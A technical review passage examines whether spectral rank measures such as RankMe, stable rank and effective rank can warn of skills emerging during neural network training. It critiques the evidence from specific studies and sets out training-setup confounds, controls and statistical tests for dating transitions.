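A useful warning would distinguish a skill about to appear from one still far off. RankMe's early value separated easy tasks from hard ones 93 per cent of the time, but among tasks of similar difficulty it predicted their order no better than chance. Billa acknowledges this and suggests that RankMe can still show whether a skill is coming. The smallest model is evidence against that, because its RankMe for multiplication collapsed and recovered as usual, but it never learned to multiply two two-digit numbers.

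The order also depends on how one defines the skill. Billa tried dating it by the log-probability of the right answer. Across five model sizes, the log-probability had completed a quarter of its eventual rise before the RankMe minimum in every hard case. It reached the halfway point after the minimum in all cases for the smallest model, but in only 22 per cent for the 85-million-parameter model. Billa rejects these definitions because accuracy was still between 0 and 15 per cent, which is reasonable if the question is when a model can do the task. Part of the early gain may also come from learning what an answer looks like, but at least some learning about the hard tasks had begun before the minimum.

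### What the collapse might contain

In modular arithmetic, RankMe fell to about 2 in models of every size. Billa suggests that this is the number of dimensions the task needs, which would match a Fourier circuit with a single frequency. But the models reached this floor thousands of steps before they could do the harder versions of the task, and the circuit that Nanda and colleagues analysed occupied ten directions rather than two. A model that gave nearly the same output for every prompt would also have a low rank, which would fit the repetitive text from early OLMo checkpoints.

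Billa trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct output from a layer's activations. Just before the smallest model acquired addition, the probe was right for 75 per cent of output tokens, while the model got 43 per cent of whole answers right. For multiplication, the figures were 76 and 44 per cent. Billa concludes that the model contained information it could not yet use.

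The two scores are not comparable, however, because one measures accuracy on single characters and the other on complete answers. If a model gets each digit right 75 per cent of the time, independently, it gets 56 per cent of two-digit answers right and 42 per cent of three-digit ones. Little or no hidden knowledge is therefore needed to explain the observed 43 per cent. The difference on copying is harder to dismiss. By the same calculation, a model with the probe's 81 per cent accuracy would copy about a third of five-digit strings correctly, but the model copied none. Comparing the probe with the model's own accuracy on single tokens would settle whether the model has hidden knowledge.

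The collapse was deeper in the layers near the output. In a four-layer model doing modular arithmetic, RankMe fell as low as 8.2 in the first layer and 1.7 in the last. Billa found the same pattern in all 32 combinations tested and describes the collapse as spreading from the top down. The later layers collapsed further, but this measurement does not establish that they collapsed sooner.

Billa tried to interfere with the collapse, but the results were inconclusive. Freezing the output layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer made the model learn it 8,000 steps earlier. With another seed, both interventions delayed learning. The unfrozen model took 19,500 steps to learn the task here, but a model of the same size took 7,500 in Billa's main results, so the variation between runs is about as large as the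 effect. Billa does not treat the experiment as reliable causal evidence.

### Why the other measures scored worse

Billa compared RankMe with four other measures in the smallest model. One was the local learning coefficient (LLC), which estimates a solution's complexity from how fast the loss rises around it. Another was the effective rank of the gradients, which shows how similar the weight changes from different examples are.

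| Measure | Behaviour during training | Hard skills it preceded |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Minimum within about 1,000 steps | 8 of 8 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Oscillates between checkpoints | 8 of 8 |
| Rank of the gradient covariance | Noisy | 8 of 8 |
| Effective rank of the gradients | Minimum at steps 5,700 to 9,400 for most hard tasks | 3 of 8 |
| LLC | Peaks near step 400, then declines | Not scored |

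Billa did not score the LLC because it showed no discrete event. But the LLC peaked near step 400, before the smallest model acquired its first hard skill at step 1,600. If an early peak counted in the same way as an early trough, the LLC would also have scored 8 out of 8. Billa also describes the LLC inconsistently, as declining steadily after its peak in one place and as rising with accuracy on modular arithmetic in another.

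The gradients' effective rank scored worst because it turned late. But its minima began around when the smallest model was learning the middle levels of addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, between steps 5,700 and 6,900. This might be a coincidence, since Billa computed one curve per task and each task has three levels. Still, it shows a problem with the scoring: a measure that always turns at the start of training gets a perfect score, while one that turns close to the event gets a low score.

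### The 49,000-step gap in Pythia-2.8B

Billa repeated the RankMe measurements on three Pythia models, using seven sets of prompts that covered grammar, arithmetic, factual recall and other skills. RankMe reached its minimum between steps 32 and 256 for every prompt set and model size. Billa expected no warning on these benchmarks because they were easy for the models, and there was none.

To test a harder skill, Billa screened seven more benchmarks for one that Pythia-2.8B learned late and chose logical deduction, in which a model works out the order of several objects from clues. Accuracy was zero up to step 10,000, 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at step 143,000, the end of training. RankMe on these prompts reached its minimum of 7.8 at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports that the collapse and recovery came about 49,000 steps before the skill appeared.

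That figure appears to be the gap between the recovery and the 24 per cent reading. Under the 50 per cent criterion that Billa applied to the small models, the gap would be about 142,000 steps. The 24 per cent reading may not reflect any skill, because the standard questions have three to seven options and guessing would score between 14 and 33 per cent. In any case, choosing a benchmark because the model learned it late guarantees a long gap after an event at step 32.

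On the same prompts, Pythia-410M's RankMe also collapsed at step 32, to 6.8, and recovered. Its accuracy reached 28 per cent at step 100,000 and then fell to 4 per cent. The collapse and recovery therefore looked much the same in Pythia-410M, which did not acquire the skill, as in the model that did.

Billa also found that ranking the seven sets of prompts by RankMe gave almost the same order in the smallest and largest Pythia models, and suggested that small models could be used to predict the geometry of larger ones. The rank correlation exceeded 0.92 at every one of the 72 checkpoints except step 32, so the orders already agreed at step 0, when both models had random weights. Much of the agreement probably comes from the prompts, since varied text gives varied activations in any network.

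The timing of the peak also depends on the prompts. In Pythia-2.8B, RankMe declined gradually from about step 1,000 onwards on the logical deduction questions. On ordinary text from the training corpus, Billa reports a decline from 520 to 484 between steps 100,000 and 143,000. Someone looking for a skill that formed at the peak would therefore search very different parts of training depending on the text they used.

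### Induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. According to Chen and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form abruptly and are associated with in-context learning. They would make a good target for a spectral indicator because they form abruptly and can be tested for directly.

Li and colleagues, Billa, and Song and colleagues did not determine when induction heads formed in the models whose rank they measured. Song and colleagues mention induction heads only as another example of an abrupt change. Billa used 16 prompts that test in-context learning, but scores on those prompts don't identify induction heads. Mainali and Teixeira came closest, with a dip in the marginalized effective rank of attention matrices, but they determined when an in-context ability appeared, not when induction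 heads formed.

RankMe of the final layer would be a poor way to detect a single new attention head. If the activations have an effective rank of 100 and the head adds one direction with 1 per cent of the variance, the effective rank rises to about 101. With 0.1 per cent of the variance, it rises to only 100.3. Over the same run, the rank might double or triple for other reasons. The head's own query-key and output-value matrices are more promising, because the rest of the network does not dilute a change there.

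Pythia's checkpoints would allow such a comparison, within limits. Its developers saved them at powers of two up to step 512 and then every 1,000 steps. If the heads formed between two of the later checkpoints, nobody could tell whether a turn in the spectrum came 500 steps before or after them.

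## Which changes in the indicators come from the training setup rather than from learning?

Even if closely spaced checkpoints showed that a rank measure changed direction at the step where an attention head formed, something else at that step might have caused the change. An indicator's curve can also bend because the learning rate rises and falls on a schedule, because weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, or because of how evenly the optimizer spreads each update over the singular directions. If the indicator is computed from activations, the choice of inputs and whether the mean is subtracted can affect the curve too.

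### Weight decay

At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength. By itself, this shrinks all singular values by the same factor and leaves the rank measures unchanged. The rank measures fall because gradients offset the decay in the directions the network uses, while the other directions keep shrinking. Those halve every $\ln 2/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or about 6,900 steps for $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. In the earlier matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, halving the small values lowers stable rank from 2 to 1.25, even if the network learns nothing new.

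*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) reports that stronger weight decay led to lower stable rank in small networks with two hidden layers of ten units, even when the networks misclassified many examples. In larger networks, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that stronger weight decay made effective rank fall further during training, and that too much of it shrank the weights almost to zero.

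Rank can also fall a long way with little increase in the loss. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) trained a language model with 257 million parameters using a form of weight decay designed to produce low-rank weights. At one setting, the mean effective rank was lower than without the decay by a factor of 2.17, but the validation loss was only 1.1 per cent higher.

Weight decay's effect on rank depends on the matrix. In Llama-2 models, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that weight decay lowered the rank of the attention heads' query-key and value matrices. But Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, found that stronger weight decay kept effective rank higher in the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

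A plausible reason is that a query-key matrix is the product of two learned matrices. Among all pairs of matrices with the same product, the smallest sum of squared entries is twice the sum of the product's singular values. Applying weight decay to both matrices therefore works roughly like penalizing the sum of the singular values, which removes directions with small singular values first. For the unembedding matrix, Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that weight decay stops a few directions from dominating.

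### What moves the rank of the unembedding matrix

Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small OLMo-style language models, using 18 training settings at each of six sizes from 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters. They measured effective rank, without squaring, as a percentage of its maximum.

| Change in training | Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Higher | Improves, then worsens |
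| Stronger weight decay | Higher | Worse in the smallest models, better in larger ones if moderate |
| Higher learning rate | Slightly lower in small models, slightly higher in large ones | Depends on model size |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of 0–1% | Higher | Worse |
| More training text | Higher | Better |
| One shared matrix for input and output embeddings | Higher | Slightly worse at 4 and 28 million parameters, slightly better at 75 million |

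Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the effect of batch size to word frequency. In small batches, common tokens dominate the gradients and repeatedly push the rows of the matrix in similar directions, while rare tokens contribute only occasionally. But every run in this comparison used 8 billion tokens, so a run with batches of 32 sequences took about 122,000 steps and one with batches of 512 took about 7,600. A random matrix with so many more rows than columns starts with an effective rank close to 100 per cent, so the large-batch models may have kept a high rank partly because they took fewer steps away from their starting point.

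The effect of more text is also uncertain. The largest text budget was sixteen times the smallest, but its batch size was also sixteen times as large, and larger batches raised effective rank on their own.

Across all the models, higher effective rank tended to go with lower loss (rank correlation −0.70). But larger models have both, and a linear adjustment for model size and amount of text weakened the correlation to −0.21. Controlling for the training settings as well brought it to −0.13, although another table in the paper gives −0.26. Adjusting with a fitted scaling law instead gave −0.72, slightly stronger than with no adjustment, so the fitted law probably failed to remove the effect of size.

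Many weak models had a high effective rank, especially those trained on little text with large batches. Models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5 had effective ranks from 40 to 80 per cent. Effective rank also did not consistently track loss on text unlike the training data. For programming code, the correlation after the linear adjustment was −0.04, and loss on text like the training data predicted loss on code much better.

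Pythia-14M gets worse late in training as its effective rank falls sharply, and earlier researchers blamed this fall for the decline. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration except for the arrangement of its attention layers, and neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. When they trained the OLMo model on less text and with smaller batches, its effective rank fell a long way, though gradually, and its loss still didn't get worse. Low rank alone therefore doesn't explain why Pythia-14M gets worse.

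### Learning-rate warm-up and decay

During warm-up the learning rate climbs from near zero, so the weights move slowly at first and then much faster. Shehper and Vaswani measured how this shifts a peak. They tracked the log-alignment ratio (LAR) of the unembedding matrix, which they define from two sets of shares. Let $p_i$ be the share of the weights' energy in singular direction $i$, $q_i$ the share of the input activations' energy along that direction, and $n$ the width of the input. Then

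$$\mathrm{LAR} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_n \sum_i p_i q_i.$$

LAR is about 0.5 in a random network and rises when weights and activations concentrate on the same directions. If both spread evenly over the same $k$ directions, LAR equals $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_n k$, and solving for $k$ gives an effective number of dimensions. In small networks that grokked, this number differed from a direct count of the activations' main directions by about 25 at memorisation, but was within about 3 of it at the end of training.

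In ten language models with 3 billion parameters, LAR peaked between steps 416 and 1,222. Warm-up ended at step 400, and in three of the five models trained with the Muon optimizer, the peak came at step 416. When Shehper and Vaswani removed warm-up from one run, the peak came earlier.

This shows that the schedule affects when LAR peaks, but the peak could still be related to learning, because a network without warm-up also starts learning sooner. Plotting LAR against the training loss instead of the step number would show whether the peak occurs at the same loss in both runs. If it does, the peak could still mark a stage of learning.

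Learning-rate decay mattered much less for LAR. Holding the rate constant after warm-up made no visible difference to the curve, although the final loss was 1.80 instead of 1.75. Other indicators may be more sensitive. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that models trained with a long stretch at a constant learning rate had lower attention rank than those trained with a smooth cosine decay, whether on less or more text. The paper's conjectured explanation is the schedule, but the models were not otherwise matched.

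### Muon and AdamW

Muon takes a matrix of averaged gradients, $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, and updates the weights in proportion to $UV^\top$, which keeps the singular directions but makes all the singular values equal. Each update therefore has nearly the highest effective rank possible, whatever the network is learning. *Musec* (2026) confirmed this for the attention and MLP layers of a GPT-style model. A rank measure computed on single updates is almost constant under Muon, so it can't show when a transition happens.

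Changing the optimizer can also remove a trough in the effective rank of the weights. When the two-layer linear network from earlier learned modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 by gradient descent, its effective rank fell from 3 to 1.17 and then rose to 2.60. With an idealised Muon, the network, task and final spectrum are the same, but each layer's value for a mode grows at the same constant rate until the mode is complete. The weakest mode therefore finishes first, and the end-to-end singular values pass through (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 1) and (4, 2, 1). Effective rank falls from 3 to 2.87 and then to 2.60, without a trough.

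In real networks, Muon consistently leaves the weights with flatter spectra than Adam, a close relative of AdamW. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found this throughout training and with different random starts. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found higher stable rank and spectral entropy under Muon in the query, key and value matrices. Activations can differ too. In a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) found that the final layer's activations had roughly twice the effective rank under Muon.

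The cleanest comparison changes only one number in the update rule. Ordinary Muon makes the gradient's singular values all equal, while *Muon$^p$* (2026) raises them to a power $p$, which gives strong directions more weight. With this change, effective rank dropped sharply early in training, whereas under ordinary Muon it declined slowly. Someone who saw only the sharp drop might well take it for a transition.

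The difference between optimizers may depend on the task. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) report that AdamW lowered stable rank in a small language model but not in a small vision transformer, while Muon preserved it in both. This is weak evidence because each condition had three runs and an AI system wrote all but one section of the paper, though the human authors say they inspected the experimental logs.

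The spectral norm varies even more between training methods. In the small language models that Shivagunde and colleagues trained on the same text, it stayed near 3 with GaLore and was between 4 and 7 with ordinary training. With Fira, it peaked at about 30 for one model size and 40 for another.

An output layer and a hidden layer in the same model may also differ in rank because they were trained with different optimizers. Current recipes often use AdamW for the embedding and output layers and Muon for the hidden matrices (Naganuma, Gomezjurado and colleagues, 2026, *Which Geometry on Which Layer?*).

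### Effective rank and overfitting at 3 billion parameters

Shehper and Vaswani trained ten 3-billion-parameter models, one with Adam and one with Muon on each of five datasets ranging from 200 million to 100 billion tokens. Each run processed 2 billion tokens, so runs on the smallest dataset went through it about ten times. The models overfit on the two smallest datasets with Adam and on the three smallest with Muon.

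Under Muon, the effective rank of the unembedding matrix separated the overfitting runs from the healthy ones. Under Adam, the difference was very small. Stable rank stayed between about 15 and 20 throughout and, according to Shehper and Vaswani, did not separate the two groups under either optimizer.

The two shares in LAR explain the result for Adam. As the Adam models overfitted, their activations spread away from the top singular direction, but that direction's share of the weights, $p_1$, did not reflect this, so no measure computed from the weights alone could have detected much. Under Muon, both shares changed.

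This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion about stable rank, because stable rank equals $1/p_1$. If overfitting changes $p_1$ under Muon, it must also change stable rank, though perhaps by too little to notice on the plot.

Muon's flat updates can't be the direct cause of the difference, since Adam updated the unembedding matrix in both sets of runs. The Muon runs also had a weight decay of 0.1 and four times the learning rate, while the Adam runs had no weight decay. Shehper and Vaswani repeated two of the Adam runs with weight decay and found almost no change in LAR. They did not report effective rank for those runs, so weight decay could still explain why that indicator works better under Muon.

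LAR itself separated the runs under both optimizers. Its shortfall relative to the 100-billion-token run followed the gap between validation and training loss. With Adam and the smallest dataset, LAR's rate of decline grew from 0.0013 to 0.0116 per 1,000 steps, while in the healthy run the rate never exceeded 0.0022. However, using the shortfall as a warning requires a comparable run that does not overfit.

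### One token can dominate the spectrum

In many language models, the first token of the input develops an enormous activation in the middle layers. Attention heads then direct much of their attention to that token although it carries little information, a pattern called an attention sink. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such a token forces the rank measures down. If its squared length is $M$ and the squared lengths of all other tokens sum to $R$, the top singular value satisfies $\sigma_1^2 \ge M$, so stable rank is at most

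$$\frac{M + R}{M} = 1 + \frac{R}{M}.$$

Suppose a passage has a first token of length 100 and a thousand ordinary tokens of length 1. Then $M$ is 10,000, $R$ is 1,000, and stable rank can't exceed 1.1, even if the ordinary tokens span hundreds of directions.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by removing the contribution that the first layer's MLP makes to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. Spectral entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that sinks appear in the layers after the one where the large activations begin.

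In two Pythia models, the large activations, the attention sinks and the fall in entropy all emerged around step 1,000 of training. The fall does coincide with a new structure, since the attention weights alone are enough to identify the sinks. But it reflects the length of the first token's vector and doesn't measure how the other tokens' vectors are arranged. Recomputing the spectrum without the first token would show whether the rest of the representation also changed. Li and colleagues' RankMe curves should be largely free of this problem, because they use only the last token of each passage.

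### The number of inputs and the mean

An activation matrix can't have a higher rank than the number of inputs used to compute it. For normally distributed activations, the participation ratio estimated from $n$ inputs is related to the true one by

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_n} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

In a layer of width 512 whose activations vary equally in every direction, the true value is 512, but the estimate is about 84 from 100 inputs, 339 from 1,000 and 464 from 5,000. When the true value is 8, 100 inputs give an estimate of 7.4. Small samples therefore flatten the high parts of a curve. With 200 inputs, for example, a true rise from 100 to 300 appears as a rise from 67 to 120. This bias can't create a peak if the number of inputs is fixed, because the estimate increases whenever the true value does, but changing the number of inputs between checkpoints can create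 a step.

In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) tested a layer of width 512 on samples of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 images, and appropriately treated the two smallest samples only as stress tests.

Conventions differ on whether to subtract the mean activation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) subtracts it by default, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not, and neither do Shehper and Vaswani. Suppose activations have variance 1 in each of 100 directions and a mean of length 3. Stable rank is 100 if the mean is subtracted. Otherwise, the second moment is $1 + 9 = 10$ along the direction of the mean and 109 in total, so stable rank is $109/10 = 10.9$. A network that only learns a constant offset would therefore show a steep fall in stable rank if the mean is not subtracted.

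A token whose vector is much longer than the others remains an outlier after centring, because among a thousand tokens it shifts the mean by only about a thousandth of its length.

### Two rank measures that disagree

In neural collapse, which can occur late in the training of a classifier, the activations for each class contract towards a single point and the class averages become evenly spaced. Truong and Phan studied it in networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, first with cross-entropy loss for 200 epochs and then with squared error. They compared the spectrum of the last hidden layer at the end of the first stage with its spectrum when within-class variation first fell below a set threshold, 135 to 160 epochs later.

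| Measure | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded rank, before | 120 | 138 | 105 |
| Thresholded rank, at collapse | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Participation ratio, before | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Participation ratio, at collapse | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

Thresholded rank, the number of singular values above one ten-thousandth of the largest, fell by more than half in every seed, but the participation ratio, which Truong and Phan call effective rank, barely changed. They conclude that the main directions already existed and that the second stage mostly removed weak ones.

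The usual effective rank, which uses unsquared singular values, might have given a third answer. If a matrix has eight singular values of 1 and 112 of 0.01, removing 70 of the small ones lowers the thresholded rank from 120 to 50 and the effective rank from 16.1 to 10.6, while the participation ratio stays at 8.0. A researcher could therefore report a large change, a moderate one or none from the same two checkpoints, depending on the measure.

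The experiment covers three seeds and one dataset, and it doesn't show why the tail disappeared. The loss function changed between the two checkpoints, the learning rate was falling, and weight decay was on throughout. A run that continued with cross-entropy would show whether the tail disappears without the new loss.

### Halving stable rank without changing the information

Even a correctly measured fall in rank need not alter what the next layer can use. Suppose a layer's activations have ten independent components, each with mean zero and variance 1. Stable rank is 10. Now let the first component grow by half, so that its variance becomes 2.25. The total variance is 11.25, and stable rank is

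$$\frac{11.25}{2.25} = 5.$$

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the ten components. When the first component grows by a factor of 1.5, dividing its weight by 1.5 keeps the probe's output the same for every input. A probe can therefore predict any label as well from the new activations as from the old ones, whether or not the growing component carries information about the label.

The other measures hardly change. The participation ratio falls from 10 to 9, the squared effective rank to 9.6, and the unsquared effective rank to 9.9. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights, or for only a few steps, might perform slightly differently because the first component is now easier to use. That difference would reflect how easily the probe learns, since the information is the same.

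### A control for each cause

The best control changes one cause and keeps the rest of the run the same, including the random seed and the order of the data. The last three controls in the table need only saved checkpoints, so it makes sense to run them first. In the others, changing the setup can also move the transition, so researchers have to date it again in every run.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
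|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Train at several decay strengths and plot the spectral norm beside the rank measure | The turn moves with the decay strength and the transition does not |
| Warm-up or decay of the learning rate | Move the end of warm-up, or hold the rate constant afterwards | The turn follows the schedule, at a different loss and a different distance from the transition |
| Batch size | Compare batch sizes at an equal number of steps, then at an equal number of examples | The turn changes with batch size in both comparisons, although the transition still occurs |
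| Optimizer | Switch the optimizer for one type of layer, with the same weight decay and a tuned learning rate | The turn disappears while the transition remains |
| Very large activations | Leave out the first token and any other token of extreme length | The turn disappears from the remaining tokens |
| Number of inputs | Recompute with half and with twice as many inputs | The size of the turn changes substantially |
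| Centring | Compute the spectrum with and without the mean | The turn appears only when the mean is left in |

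## How can an indicator be tested against a transition whose timing is known?

An indicator could pass every control in that table and still turn at times that have nothing to do with new structure. A full test of whether its turns mark transitions has six steps:

1. Choose a target and date it without using singular values.
2. Before looking at any indicator curve, fix the matrix, the layer, the smoothing and the rule for what counts as a peak.
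3. Include runs in which the transition never happens.
4. Count hits and false alarms over many random seeds, and measure how far each alarm leads or lags the target.
5. Score the training loss and the norm of the weights by the same rules.
6. Move or block the transition, and check whether the indicator's turn moves or disappears with it.

### What each target can prove

| Target | How researchers date it | What a match would support | Main weakness |
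|---|---|---|---|
| Modes of a deep linear network | Exact formula | The indicator responds when a network learns a new direction | No nonlinear structure |
| Fourier circuit in modular addition | Losses computed with only the key frequencies, or without them | The indicator follows a known mechanism | The circuit forms over thousands of steps |
| Induction heads | Attention to repeated tokens in random text | The indicator detects a mechanism in a language model | Other changes happen at the same time |
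| Syntactic heads in BERT | Attention between grammatically related words | The turn depends on the heads, if it vanishes when a penalty blocks them | The penalty also changes the attention weights |
| Known factors in synthetic images | Simple readouts of each factor | The indicator responds to what the network encodes | Few such datasets, and small networks |
| Benchmark score | Accuracy above a threshold | A skill appeared at about the same time | The date depends on the threshold, and no structure is identified |

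The linear network is a sensible first test, because a method that can't find transitions there is unlikely to find them elsewhere. For language models, induction heads are the most useful target. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, dated their formation in a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters. They gave the model 10,000 random sequences containing a repeated token and measured how strongly each head attended to the first occurrence. Two heads in the second layer developed this behaviour between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

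Even this transition has a long build-up. The heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to read from each other's outputs before step 6,500, when the change was not yet visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, also cites evidence that many heads can develop induction-like behaviour gradually while their combined effect appears suddenly. An indicator computed on one head might therefore have no sharp event to detect.

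### One circuit, several dates

The Fourier circuit is the best understood target, but its formation does not have a single date. In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) analysed 500 checkpoints of a one-layer transformer trained on addition with $p = 113$. The test loss peaked at epoch 1,420. It had completed 5 per cent of its fall by epoch 2,390 and 95 per cent by epoch 9,830. Test accuracy was 51 per cent at epoch 9,400. The share of output variation explained by the five key frequencies passed 0.1 at epoch 5,400 and 0.9 at epoch 11,400.

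If stable rank peaked at epoch 4,000 in this run, the peak would come 1,610 epochs after the test loss began to fall, but 1,400 epochs before the frequencies explained 10% of the output and 5,400 epochs before accuracy reached 50%. A researcher who chose which of these events marked the transition after seeing the peak could report that the peak came either before or after the transition.

Fuentes and colleagues avoided this by fixing their reference epochs from the loss curves before computing their indicator. The indicator describes how much one part of the network distorts small circles in its inputs, with 0 for no distortion, and is not a rank measure. They required at least 60 per cent of its total change to come before epoch 2,390 for at least four of the five key frequencies.

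All five passed, but one did so only because its starting and final values differed by just 0.0035, which made its fraction about 44. Three of the other four still passed with a stricter cutoff at epoch 500.

But the criterion was too easy to meet. The median distortion had fallen from 0.94 to 0.49 by epoch 200, before the network memorised its training data at epoch 476. Any quantity that settles early in training would pass, as the RankMe minimum did in Billa's experiments. The comparison also covers only one run and includes no network that failed to generalise. Declaring a criterion in advance prevents researchers from adjusting it to suit the result, but an irrelevant indicator should also probably fail it.

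Declared thresholds were more informative in a second test, which examined whether distortion predicted how confidently the network answered individual problems. Fuentes and colleagues had set a minimum correlation of 0.20, but the strongest correlation in the main analysis was 0.026. They reported that the indicator was not a useful predictor.

### How often would a random peak match?

Suppose a run has 200 checkpoints and an indicator has ten peaks at random positions. A peak counts as a hit if it falls within five checkpoints of the target on either side, so the window covers 11 checkpoints. Each peak misses with probability $1 - 11/200 = 0.945$, and the chance that at least one of them hits is

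$$1 - 0.945^{10} = 0.43.$$

An indicator unrelated to the transition would therefore appear to detect it 43 per cent of the time. The table shows how this rate depends on the rules.

| Test | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| One peak | 5.5% |
| Ten peaks | 43% |
| Ten peaks, counting only those one to five checkpoints before the target | 22% |
| Ten peaks in each of five unrelated indicators | 94% |
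| Ten peaks, with peaks and target all in the first 50 checkpoints | 92% |

The last row matters most for language models, where rank measures and skills both change quickly early in training. Curves that do this will often change direction at about the same time.

More seeds help rule out luck. With a chance rate of 43 per cent, an unrelated indicator would hit in seven or more of ten seeds about 8 per cent of the time, and in eight or more about 2 per cent. This assumes the peaks fall independently in each seed, which is false if all runs share a learning-rate schedule. For example, a peak that always comes at the end of warm-up could hit in all ten seeds if the transition also tended to happen then.

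Swapping indicators between runs with different seeds can show whether an indicator tracks the transition in each run or only its typical time. This means scoring each run's indicator against the transitions in the other runs. If the hit rate is as high as when the indicator and transition come from the same run, the indicator gives only the typical time. The test works only if the timing varies between seeds. The regression models that Hoogland and colleagues trained developed at almost the same times in all five seeds, so more seeds of that kind would add little evidence.

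Estimating a false-alarm rate also takes many runs. If an indicator gives no alarm in any of 13 runs without a transition, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### Smoothing that looks ahead

Researchers usually smooth a noisy indicator before they look for peaks. A centred moving average replaces each value with the average of its neighbours on both sides, so every smoothed value includes some later checkpoints. Suppose an indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at checkpoint 100, the average covers 21 checkpoints, and an alarm sounds when the smoothed value passes 0.1. With a centred average, the alarm sounds at checkpoint 92, eight checkpoints before the jump, whereas with an average of the current value and the 20 before it, the alarm sounds at checkpoint 102.

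Any claim of advance warning therefore requires smoothing that uses only past values. The peak-finding rule must also use only past values, so it can't identify a peak until the curve has started to fall. If the rule requires three lower values in a row, the alarm comes at least three checkpoints after the peak, and the lead time must be measured from the alarm.

Researchers can date the target transition after training, with as much hindsight as they like, because the date is meant to mark when the transition happened.

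Change-point detection offers ready-made rules that use only the past. One of the oldest, CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become too large to be noise. Let $v_t$ be the indicator's latest change, measured in standard deviations from its usual change. The rule for upward shifts is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + v_t - 0.5),$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold. A single large deviation can trigger it, and so can a long series of small ones. For example, if $v_t$ moves to 1 and stays there, $S_t$ grows by 0.5 at each checkpoint and takes ten to reach a threshold of 5. Two common alternatives are EWMA, which averages past values with more weight on recent ones, and Page-Hinkley, which compares a running sum with its own lowest and highest points so far.

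### An encoder that forgets

The most complete test of this kind, Kakati's *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026), used all three methods. The transition was a loss of learned information rather than the formation of new structure. It occurred in small image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, during training without labels.

Kakati generated images of simulated particle showers from three known factors: the particle's energy and two numbers that set the shower's shape. Kakati then trained an encoder on the images with a reduced version of LeJEPA, which rewards the encoder for representing two versions of each image alike. A second term in the loss, SIGReg, pushes the representations towards a standard normal distribution. Both versions of an image had the same three factors and differed only in random scatter, so discarding the factors would not obviously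 have lowered the loss.

At each checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder and fitted a regularised linear regression to predict the three factors from its features. Readability is the average share of variance that the regression explained on new images. Kakati counted a run as a decline if readability ended at least 0.07 below its peak, and dated the onset to the first checkpoint at which readability had fallen by a fifth of the total drop.

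Readability rose and then fell abruptly in nine of the ten runs with the default settings. In nearly all declining runs across the experiments, the same combination of the three factors became unreadable while the others stayed readable. The loss continued to fall during the decline, and RankMe continued to rise. Kakati examined 13 declining runs more closely. RankMe rose in all 13 between the last checkpoint well before the onset and the end of training, and it still rose in 11 of them after the mean was subtracted. Someone watching for a collapse in rank would have missed the decline and thought the encoder was improving.

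Kakati then tested whether label-free signals could have raised an alarm in 41 runs, of which 28 declined and 13 did not. Of the 28 declines, 26 could be scored. The alarm thresholds came from eight separate control runs, which used a different distribution of shapes and did not decline. An alarm counted as timely if it was the first in its run and came within ten epochs before or after the onset of the decline. The table gives each signal's best result across all its variants, detection methods and threshold procedures.

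| Signal | What it measures | Timely alarms in 26 declines |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | Distance from a normal distribution | 9 |
| TwoNN | Intrinsic dimension, from nearest neighbours | 9 |
| $\alpha_{\text{ReQ}}$, mean not subtracted | How fast the eigenvalues decay | 9 |
| RankMe | Effective rank of the activations | 6 |
| $\kappa$ | Largest singular value divided by the smallest one kept | 5 |
| NE-Sum | Sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the largest | 4 |
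| Training loss | Error on the training objective | 4 |
| Feature standard deviation | Overall spread of the features | 4 |
| LiDAR | Effective rank of differences between groups of images | 3 |
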